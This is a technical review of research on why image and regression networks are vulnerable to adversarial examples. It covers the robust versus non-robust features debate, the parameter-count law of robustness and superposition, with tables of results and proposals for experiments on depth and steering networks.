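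Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes of normally distributed data. The best classifier weights each direction by the distance of the class averages from the boundary, divided by the variance. If one direction has averages at 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, and another has averages at 0.1 and −0.1 and a variance of 0.0025, the weights are 1 and 40. An average example of the first class scores 5, and a perturbation of 0.125 along the second direction reduces its score to zero.

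This resembles the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described, but they attributed strong tilting to overfitting. In this example, the sensitive direction separates the classes better than the other, so using it improves accuracy on new data too.

### Training on robustified images

To test whether vulnerability depends on the training data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and planes. The procedure was as follows:

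1. Train a robust network on the original photographs with adversarial training.
2. For each training photograph, pick another one at random as a starting image.
3. Change the starting image until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to the first photograph.
4. Give the result the first photograph's label.
5. Train a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way.

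The changed image should contain the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the random starting image, so they should not predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The table shows percent accuracy on the original test photographs, with attack budgets in the Euclidean norm. A budget of 0.5 allows a typical change of about 2.3 brightness steps per colour value.

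| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on robustified images produced a partly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. This network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

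### Learning the real task from false labels

The second experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves contain useful patterns:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each photograph.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier output the target class.
4. Label the perturbed photograph with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these photographs alone, and test it on clean photographs with their correct labels.

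A perturbed photograph of a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog, so the label looks wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images should still recognise some real cats if the perturbations contain patterns that real cats also have. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new network would learn those quirks and do badly on clean photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every image in a class the same wrong label. They also used nine groups of classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on clean test photographs, in percent.

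| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either data set. The fixed targets give stronger evidence, despite the lower accuracy. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify clean images of dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned largely from the perturbations.

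Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that this result also implies that someone could sabotage training by perturbing each training photograph towards another class while leaving its label correct. By the same reasoning, a CIFAR-10 network trained on those photographs would give a predictable wrong label to 43.7% of clean photographs.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports non-robust features in medical classification too, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that they can mislead standard classifiers even without an attack. It identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones.

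### Could the new network have learned something else?

A perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the attacker picks each image's target label at random, the original feature doesn't predict that label, but the attack raises the feature by 0.1 when the label is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the label is "dog". A new network could learn from that small difference.

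Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only provably robust features. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs was 23.5% after training with random targets, but 6.8% with fixed targets, which is worse than guessing. The 23.5% is a lower limit because more complex robust features might leak more. Goh concluded that non-robust features could plausibly explain most of the accuracy with fixed targets.

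The wrong labels may also carry information about the network that produced them. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training photographs that the first had misclassified, unperturbed and with the first network's wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Learning from another network's mistakes in this way is related to distillation, in which one network learns to copy another.

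*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that such copying works only if the mistakes involve useful features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may call a horse on grass a frog, and a second network trained on that mistake can learn that frogs often appear on green. This fits the fixed-target result well, because there the visible content suggests the wrong class.

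### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can avoid useful features altogether. He trained ten other networks for the same task and searched for perturbations that fooled the target network f while the others, f₁ to f₁₀, continued to give the correct answer:

minimise L(f, x + η, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x + η, correct label)

With a max-norm budget of 8/255, these perturbations produced the chosen wrong label in 98.6% of cases. On a newly trained network they did so in 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for perturbations made by standard projected gradient descent.

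Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows the percentage of clean photographs that the new network labeled correctly, and the percentage that it gave the false label assigned to their class in the training data.

| Perturbation | Correct label | False label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, max norm | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Non-transferring, max norm | 2.5 | 75.9 |
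| Standard, Euclidean norm | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Non-transferring, Euclidean norm | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new network learned almost nothing about the real task from the perturbations that did not transfer, so it learned from the visible content instead. This result is also evidence against the view that any wrong labels from a trained network are enough to copy it.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing faults in networks can't remove the vulnerability as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. They say they never claimed that all of them do. They also say that networks trained on the team's own fixed-target data learned the non-robust features better than the visible content. In Nakkiran's tests with standard perturbations, this was true for the Euclidean norm but not for the max norm, so which features networks learn better depends on the attack.

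Another of Nakkiran's examples has no fragile pattern in the data. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a deep network that fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

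Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every data set has such features. For example, one could add to a robust feature, such as average brightness, a function that is zero on every real image but changes sharply nearby. The combined feature is as useful as brightness on real images, but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea, since it also admits mixtures of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. They point out that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. With fixed targets, a perturbation would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

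### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call adversarial examples that don't exploit features of the data "adversarial bugs". To identify these bugs, they trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided that by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the perturbation affects only the attacked network, while a value of 1 means that it changes the copies' output as much as a real change of class typically would.

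The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

| Budget (brightness steps) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
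| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5 |

Bugs are common among the smallest perturbations that fool an ordinary network, but almost absent at the usual budget of 8. Bugs therefore seem to need less change to the image, while gradient attacks tend to alter useful features once the budget is large enough. At the same budget, the shares for the adversarially trained network are based on far fewer successful attacks, since it still classified 78.8% of images correctly at a budget of 5.

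Sharpness-aware minimisation made bugs rarer but left the useful features as fragile as before. The smallest perturbation that altered these features averaged about 3 brightness steps per value with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with 13 after adversarial training. This suggests that bugs and fragile useful features are at least partly separate weaknesses.

Crawford and colleagues also slightly rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured the perturbed images, as they had done with the training images. Standard adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

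This measure counts any perturbation that fools the copies as one that changes useful features, but copies of one architecture can also share a design fault. For instance, the fault in FlowNetC's correlation layer would affect every copy, so the measure could wrongly attribute its effects to features of the data.

### Robust and non-robust features overlap

Training on robustified images protects networks less than the first experiment suggested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, to test networks trained on these images. One network classified only 12.4% of images correctly when the attack had a budget of 4/255. Li and colleagues concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

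Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap. At a budget of 8/255, their network trained on robustified images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to make those images. But more than 90% of the successful attacks at this budget changed features that the copies also used, so a lack of protection against bugs doesn't explain the gap. The robustified images apparently still contained non-robust features, and the network learned them again during ordinary training.

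This could happen if non-robust features are parts of robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) gives the example of a dog. The dog's overall shape may be a robust feature, while the texture of its nose is small enough for a perturbation to alter. The texture looks meaningless on its own, but it is part of a pattern that people recognise and not an accident of the data set.

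To test this idea, Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed images with false labels, so that they would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested these classifiers on robustified images, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the classifiers should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, classifiers trained with random targets scored 21% to 23%, and those trained with fixed targets scored 11% to 14%. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%, they scored 24% to 31% with random targets and 22% to 24% with fixed targets.

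The ImageNet result is more convincing because fixed targets make robust features misleading and should push accuracy below chance. But the test assumes that robustified images contain no independent non-robust features. If some remain, as the later results by Crawford and colleagues suggest they might, a classifier could score above chance without any overlap between robust and non-robust features.

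### Are these features useful to other learning methods?

Li and colleagues also asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with the features of a robust classifier and one with those of an ordinary classifier, and trained networks on each with four methods:

- Supervised learning predicts the label.
- Contrastive learning gives similar internal features to altered copies of the same image.
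- Masked image modelling fills in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion removes noise from an image.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and compared its accuracy with the result for original photographs. With the method that did worst, the robust version kept 79% of the original accuracy and the non-robust version only 31%. With supervised learning, both versions worked well. They therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts for one learning method rather than generally useful features.

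Non-robust features taken from a classifier were of little use for masked image modelling and diffusion, which are themselves regression tasks, so it is risky to extend results from classifiers to other networks. An attacker can still exploit these features in a classifier, because an attack needs only features that the attacked network uses. Networks trained by masked image modelling or diffusion may also have non-robust features of their own, and current depth networks often start from such models.

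### Features that predict a number

Ordinary training rewards a regression network, like a classifier, for using any pattern that lowers its error on clean data, including fragile ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines non-robust features for one regression task, reproducing the input, as those that an attack can change so much that they no longer match their original values. That definition works for copying an input, but it doesn't identify which patterns in a photograph help to predict a distance.

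The following invented example, which comes from none of these studies, shows how the idea could apply to distances. Let y be the quantity to predict, such as a distance measured relative to the average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. A network can use two kinds of cue:

- One strong cue equals y plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- Each of 1,000 weak cues equals 0.1y plus its own normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

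A single weak cue is nearly useless, but averaging all 1,000 cancels most of the noise. Ten times their average equals y plus noise with a variance of 100/1,000, or 0.10. The strong cue's noise has a variance of 0.25, so the weak cues together give the better estimate.

Now let an attacker shift every cue by up to 0.1. This moves the strong cue's estimate by at most 0.1. But the attacker can shift all the weak cues in the same direction, which moves their average by 0.1 and the estimate by 1. If the clean error has standard deviation σ and the attacker increases its size by a, the average squared error becomes

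σ² + 2aσ√(2/π) + a²

This gives 0.25 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.34 for the strong cue and 0.10 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.60 for the weak ones. The table also includes the linear combination that minimises error on clean data, as ordinary training aims to do.

| Estimate | Squared error, clean | Squared error, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Ten times the average of the weak cues | 0.10 | 1.60 |
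| Best combination for clean data | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Always predicting the average value of y | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best combination for clean data relies mainly on the weak cues, so under attack its error rises to more than twice that of the strong cue alone. The weak cues really do predict y, so overfitting isn't the cause. With 10,000 weak cues, the clean error would fall to 0.01, but the error under attack would still be 1.17.

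The definition by Ilyas and colleagues would not capture this failure. After scaling, the weak cues' average has a correlation of 0.95 with y on clean data and 0.19 under the attack that lowers the correlation most. The average still counts as robustly useful because 0.19 is positive. The correlation would become negative only if the attacker could shift each cue by more than about 0.125. The strong cue's correlation falls only from 0.89 to 0.82.

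Correlation is a poor measure of damage here because a prediction can be badly wrong without falling on the wrong side of the average. For example, adding 10 metres to every predicted distance wouldn't change the correlation. A better definition for regression would use error. A feature would be useful if it predicts clean data better than a constant does, and non-robust if an attack can make its predictions worse than that constant. By this standard, the weak cues become non-robust when the attacker can shift each one by more than about 0.073.

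The example shows that fragile features can be useful for regression, but not that real depth networks depend on them. Results on simple Gaussian data may also not carry over to real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a two-class problem in which a classifier can achieve perfect clean accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, but this is not true of CIFAR-10.

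### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published relabelling experiment for segmentation, depth estimation or networks that output a single number. A steering network would allow the simplest version:

1. Train a network to predict the steering angle from road photographs.
2. Perturb each photograph until the network steers by the same angle in the opposite direction.
3. Train a new network on the perturbed photographs with the reversed angles as labels.
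4. Test the new network on clean photographs.

On clean photographs, the new network would steer the wrong way if it had learned from the visible road, but would tend to steer the right way if it had learned from non-robust features. As a control, a second run would use perturbations that don't transfer, like Nakkiran's, and the network trained on them should steer the wrong way.

For segmentation, a fixed rule could label every road pixel "building" and every building pixel "road". A network that labels clean roads correctly after training on such data could not have learned to do so from their appearance or position. Using label maps from other streets would be a weaker test, because a network could score well just by learning the usual layout.

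This test is harder to run on depth networks, because the false distances must contradict the visible scene and the attack must be able to produce them. Wong and colleagues could make a network predict a street mirrored from left to right, but they could not fully turn the prediction upside down, so mirrored depth maps would be the safer choice. However, streets are often roughly symmetrical, so a mirrored map may be close to the true one. The new network would therefore have to do better than one that always predicts the average depth map.

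Existing results on dense networks don't settle whether non-robust features explain their vulnerability. Hu and Okatani found that attacks on depth act mostly through pixels the network doesn't need. Removing those pixels still raised the error on clean images from 0.56 to 0.68 metres, so they carry some useful information, but this doesn't show that the attacks exploited that information. FlowNetC's vulnerability to striped patches has a different cause, since its correlation layer wrongly registers repeated stripes as motion.

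### What robust segmentation networks respond to

The most relevant evidence from dense networks is indirect and concerns their gradients. In the model with two normally distributed classes, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training can bring a classifier's gradient closer to the direction between the class averages. Following a robust network's gradient should therefore change an image in ways a person recognises.

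Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, tested this on segmentation. He replaced a 100-by-100-pixel square in each photograph with its average colour. He then changed the image to make the network output the correct label map, penalising changes outside the square. The networks had never learned to fill in images, so any recognisable detail had to come from their gradients.

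An ordinary network filled the square with fine, meaningless patterns. Two adversarially trained networks usually produced plausible shapes and colours, such as an aircraft's rudder or a row of windows. A network with an adversarially trained backbone but ordinary segmentation training did better than the ordinary network but worse than these two. The table shows mean intersection over union in percent, with an attack budget of 0.03.

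| Network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 backbone | 60.5 | 2.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50 backbone only | 19.0 | 7.9 |
| Adversarially trained, ResNet-50 backbone | 32.2 | 15.5 |
| Adversarially trained, ResNet-101 backbone | 6.8 | 4.5 |

These results are consistent with the idea that ordinary segmentation networks use fragile patterns and that adversarial training discourages this. The robust networks may have scored lower on clean images because they stopped using useful features. But the scores could also be lower because Sandoval-Segura lacked the computing power to finish the adversarial training.

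The evidence from the images is limited too. Sandoval-Segura judged a few examples by eye, and the networks failed on some details. One produced a convincing right headlight on a car but not a matching left one, and neither could produce a face. The images also looked less realistic than those other researchers had made with a robust classifier.

Recognisable gradients are also not a reliable sign of robustness. Sandoval-Segura cites work in which training against a weak attack produced such gradients with little or no gain in robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found them only in classifiers of intermediate robustness. Even where they accompany robustness, they don't show that the meaningless patterns in an ordinary network's gradients help it to label clean images, which the relabelling experiment would test.

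## Does limited network capacity explain it?

Limited capacity probably explains part of the vulnerability. A network can lack capacity in two ways. It can have too few parameters (adjustable weights) to fit its training data smoothly, or too few dimensions in a layer to keep its features separate. A theorem links the number of parameters to how steep the network's function must be at its steepest point. Experiments, mostly on small artificial models, link packing features into too few dimensions to vulnerability. The papers on both ideas tested toy models and image classifiers, but not networks that predict depth or motion.

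### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. If the constant is 5, moving the image a distance of 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.05. A small constant therefore guarantees robustness to small perturbations.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network f with p parameters that learns from n images of d values each. The correct outputs yᵢ contain some noise, with variance σ². Under conditions explained below, they proved that fitting the training outputs more closely than the noise level makes a large Lipschitz constant unavoidable if p is small:

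average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε  ⟹  Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here ε is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n numbers, but a smooth fit needs about nd parameters. For 60,000 handwritten digits (n) of 784 pixels each (d), √(nd/p) is 28 with 60,000 parameters (p), 6.9 with a million, and 1 with 47 million.

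The theorem is about regression with real-valued outputs and squared error. Bubeck and Sellke chose this setting because Lipschitz constants suit regression better than they suit classification, and they sketched an extension to other losses.

### Why smoothness takes parameters

The noise is the part of the correct output that the image doesn't determine. Suppose two almost identical photographs of a car have recorded distances of 10 and 12 metres. The best prediction for both is about 11, with a squared error of about 1. A network can do better on the training data only by using tiny differences between the photographs to memorise the two distances. Without noise, a smooth function might fit the training data perfectly, and the theorem would not hold.

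Another condition is that the parameters aren't enormous and that small changes to them have a limited effect on the output. Otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could encode every possible function, and counting parameters would be meaningless. Ordinary neural networks with bounded weights meet this condition.

The images must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. For a function with Lipschitz constant L,

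P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

where c depends on the distribution of the images. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, at most about 3 images in ten million give an output more than 0.2 from the average. With L = 10, the formula gives no useful limit. Isoperimetry holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Real photographs may not satisfy it.

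The proof combines these conditions. Suppose the labels are random, half of them 1 and half −1. A smooth function is nearly constant on most images, so it can't match both labels, and its chance of fitting all n images is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about

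exp(p − nd/L²)

This is close to zero unless L is at least of the order √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound is nearly the best possible for points spread over a sphere. Such points usually lie far apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump at each training image, whose height equals that image's label. Storing the images and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, almost exactly nd.

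### A steep point somewhere is not an attack everywhere

The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope, which may occur far from any real photograph. The steep part can also be very short. If an output rises by 0.001 over a distance of 0.00001 and is flat elsewhere, the Lipschitz constant is 100, but no attack can change the output by more than 0.001. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data even if its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

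Fitting wrong labels can still make a network vulnerable on typical images, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. In Nakkiran's experiment with nearly black and nearly white images, a network became vulnerable on almost every test image after it fitted the wrong labels.

The theorem also doesn't show that large networks are robust. Its bound permits a smooth fit when p is large, but ordinary training may find a steep one. Among ordinary segmentation networks, for example, the small E-Net was often about as robust as the far larger Dilated-Net. This is consistent with the theorem, because neither network was necessarily close to the smoothest fit its size allows.

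Bubeck and Sellke compared their bound with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension d of 15 to 150. For n training images, the rule p ≈ nd then gives one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the rule gives 10 to 100 billion, whereas the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

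They called this comparison "highly speculative", and the constants in the proof are another reason for caution. In the version for a finite set of functions, the factor in front of the square root is about ε/100, so the proved minimum for digits and a million parameters is below 0.07 rather than 6.9. The theorem is good reason to expect that smooth fits need more parameters, but it can't predict how many a particular data set needs.

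### Other data and other losses

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry condition and required only that the images lie within a bounded region. Their lower bound is √(n/p), which is smaller than the bound under isoperimetry by a factor of √d. They suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit on general data. But a weaker lower bound doesn't prove this, and the stronger bound still applies wherever isoperimetry holds.

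They also proved a lower bound, of order n^(1/d), on how fast a function must change to fit n images of effective dimension d with noisy labels, however many parameters the model has. As more images fill the same region, the distance between neighbours shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so the function has to change faster to fit neighbours with different labels. For ten million images, n^(1/d) is 1.5 if the effective dimension is 40, and barely above 1 if it is 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image. The bound is therefore no practical obstacle to fitting photographs smoothly, although in principle more data could make a smooth fit impossible.

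*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and to networks with K outputs. For a fixed ε, the bound for K outputs is at least K times smaller than for a single output. A 224 by 224 depth map has 50,176 outputs, which would make the bound negligible. But if the loss sums the errors over all pixels, ε can also grow with K, which may offset the reduction.

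Lipschitz constants are less informative for classifiers, because doubling all the class scores doubles the constant without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. It proves that, under similar conditions, this distance is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)) for a classifier that fits noisy labels, apart from a small term that doesn't depend on p. If p equals n, this is 1/√d, or about 4% of an image's length for the digits. Unlike the Lipschitz bound, this result concerns typical images, but it doesn't apply to regression, which has no decision boundary.

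Their experiments fit the theorem. They trained classifiers of different widths until each labelled at least 99% of its training images correctly, then used attacks to estimate the distance to the boundary. The distance generally increased with width, then levelled off. Clean accuracy followed a similar pattern, so greater width may have helped by producing better classifiers. On small photographs, the fully connected networks labelled only about half of the test images correctly.

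### Robustness on new images

The original theorem compares error on clean training images with steepness, while attackers usually target new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied it by measuring the worst squared error within a distance ρ of each image. If the clean training error is R, the worst-case training error is at most

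(√R + Lρ)²

The average error on new images can't be lower than the noise level σ², with or without an attack. If σ² = 0.25, R = 0.16, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the worst-case error is at most 0.20 on the training images but at least 0.25 on new ones, so some of the robustness achieved in training doesn't carry over.

This gap is mostly ordinary overfitting. With no attack, the same formula guarantees a gap of 0.09, larger than the 0.05 it guarantees with the attack. More and colleagues also found that the Lipschitz bound is still of order n^(1/d) for all functions of a given smoothness, but that it also depends on the size of the perturbation when they consider only functions with a small loss.

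### What the parameter bound implies for depth and steering

The theorem applies only to networks that fit noise, and many dense networks may not. A training set of 40,000 images of 640 by 192 pixels, each with a full depth map, contains 4.9 billion distances. If the noise were independent at every pixel, a network with tens of millions of parameters could hardly memorise it. But if the main uncertainty were the scale of each scene, the network would have only 40,000 numbers to memorise and might fit them.

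An autoencoder that copies its input has no noise of this kind, because the input fully determines the correct output. The theorem therefore can't explain why some autoencoders are vulnerable.

A steering network would be easier to test because it has one output per image. Researchers could train networks of several sizes to the same training error, below the noise level, and compare how much a small perturbation changes the predicted steering angle. If the number of parameters is the limit, adversarial training should make a large network much smoother than a small one at the same training error. Ordinary training might produce no difference, for the reasons above.

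### Too few dimensions for the features

A layer that outputs 512 numbers has 512 dimensions. Researchers often model a feature, such as a texture or an object part, as a direction in this space. A network can keep 512 features separate by giving each one a direction at right angles to all the others. To represent more features, it has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The resulting disturbance between features is called interference.

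Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer contains the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. To read feature 1, the next layer multiplies this sum by v₁, number by number, and adds up the products. Since the overlap between any two directions is −0.5, the result is

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

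When only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as features are rarely active together.

An attacker can activate overlapping features together. Suppose each feature's strength can change by at most 0.1. Lowering feature 1 to 0.9 and raising the other two to 0.1 gives a reading of 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8. The correct reading is 0.9, so interference causes an error of 0.1. In three dimensions, the features would not overlap and there would be no error.

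Many weak overlaps can have the same effect. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 200 others, changing each of those by 0.01 moves its reading by 0.2. Small changes add up here as they do in the linear explanation, but superposition may also explain where some of the sensitive weights come from.

### Toy models with crowded features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks were trained to minimise squared error, so they are regression networks, but their inputs are lists of numbers rather than images.

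The researchers varied how often each feature was active, from 100% to 10% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them in the same 20 dimensions, and a perturbation with 10% of the typical input's Euclidean length caused more damage. With an attack designed from the known feature directions, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Changing how often features are active also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested whether making networks more robust changes how they represent features. They trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. These networks were more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

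Vulnerability depended on more than the number of features per dimension. It dropped temporarily when networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The robust networks were also often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis think some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Do attacks follow the overlaps?

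In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested whether the overlaps between features predict the attack itself. They built an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the true label after every perturbation.

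Their linear networks squeezed the evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions for the original class and the target, the best perturbation under the Euclidean norm points along

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Projected gradient descent found nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attack attempts found no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true label.

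Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, image classifiers built on attention, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the model's label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual effects for attacks with a budget of 2/255.

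| Images | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.5 dimensions per class | 1 dimension per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Attacks followed the overlaps closely only when the layer was very narrow. With one dimension per class, attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded, but the overlaps predicted little about them, so crowding among the class directions can't be the whole explanation. Features may still overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

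They also trained networks without the narrow layer but with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the number of effective dimensions in which the internal features varied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that this common form of regularisation may create vulnerability. However, the correlation measures what an attack looks like, not how easily it succeeds. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, a strong enough penalty on large weights reduced vulnerability.

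### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Researchers don't know the true features of a real image network, so they estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of features and describe each set of activations with only a few of them. Activations with more superposition should be harder to describe this way.

Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the classifier ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with different attack strengths. The more robust the network, the better a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct its activations from the same number of features. They take this as evidence that robust training reduces superposition, and they could think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that robust networks' activations vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

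They also counted how many features were active for clean and perturbed images.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The large increase in the last stage fits the idea that iterated attacks activate many interfering features. But a sparse autoencoder may respond this way to any unusual image, and a comparison with random noise of the same size would help rule that out. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't directly change superposition in a real network, so their ResNet18 results can't show that superposition causes vulnerability there.

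### Does robust training always reduce superposition?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) proposes that robust training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. The paper used the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features scaled by 6.0 and 70 weak ones scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four activity levels tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

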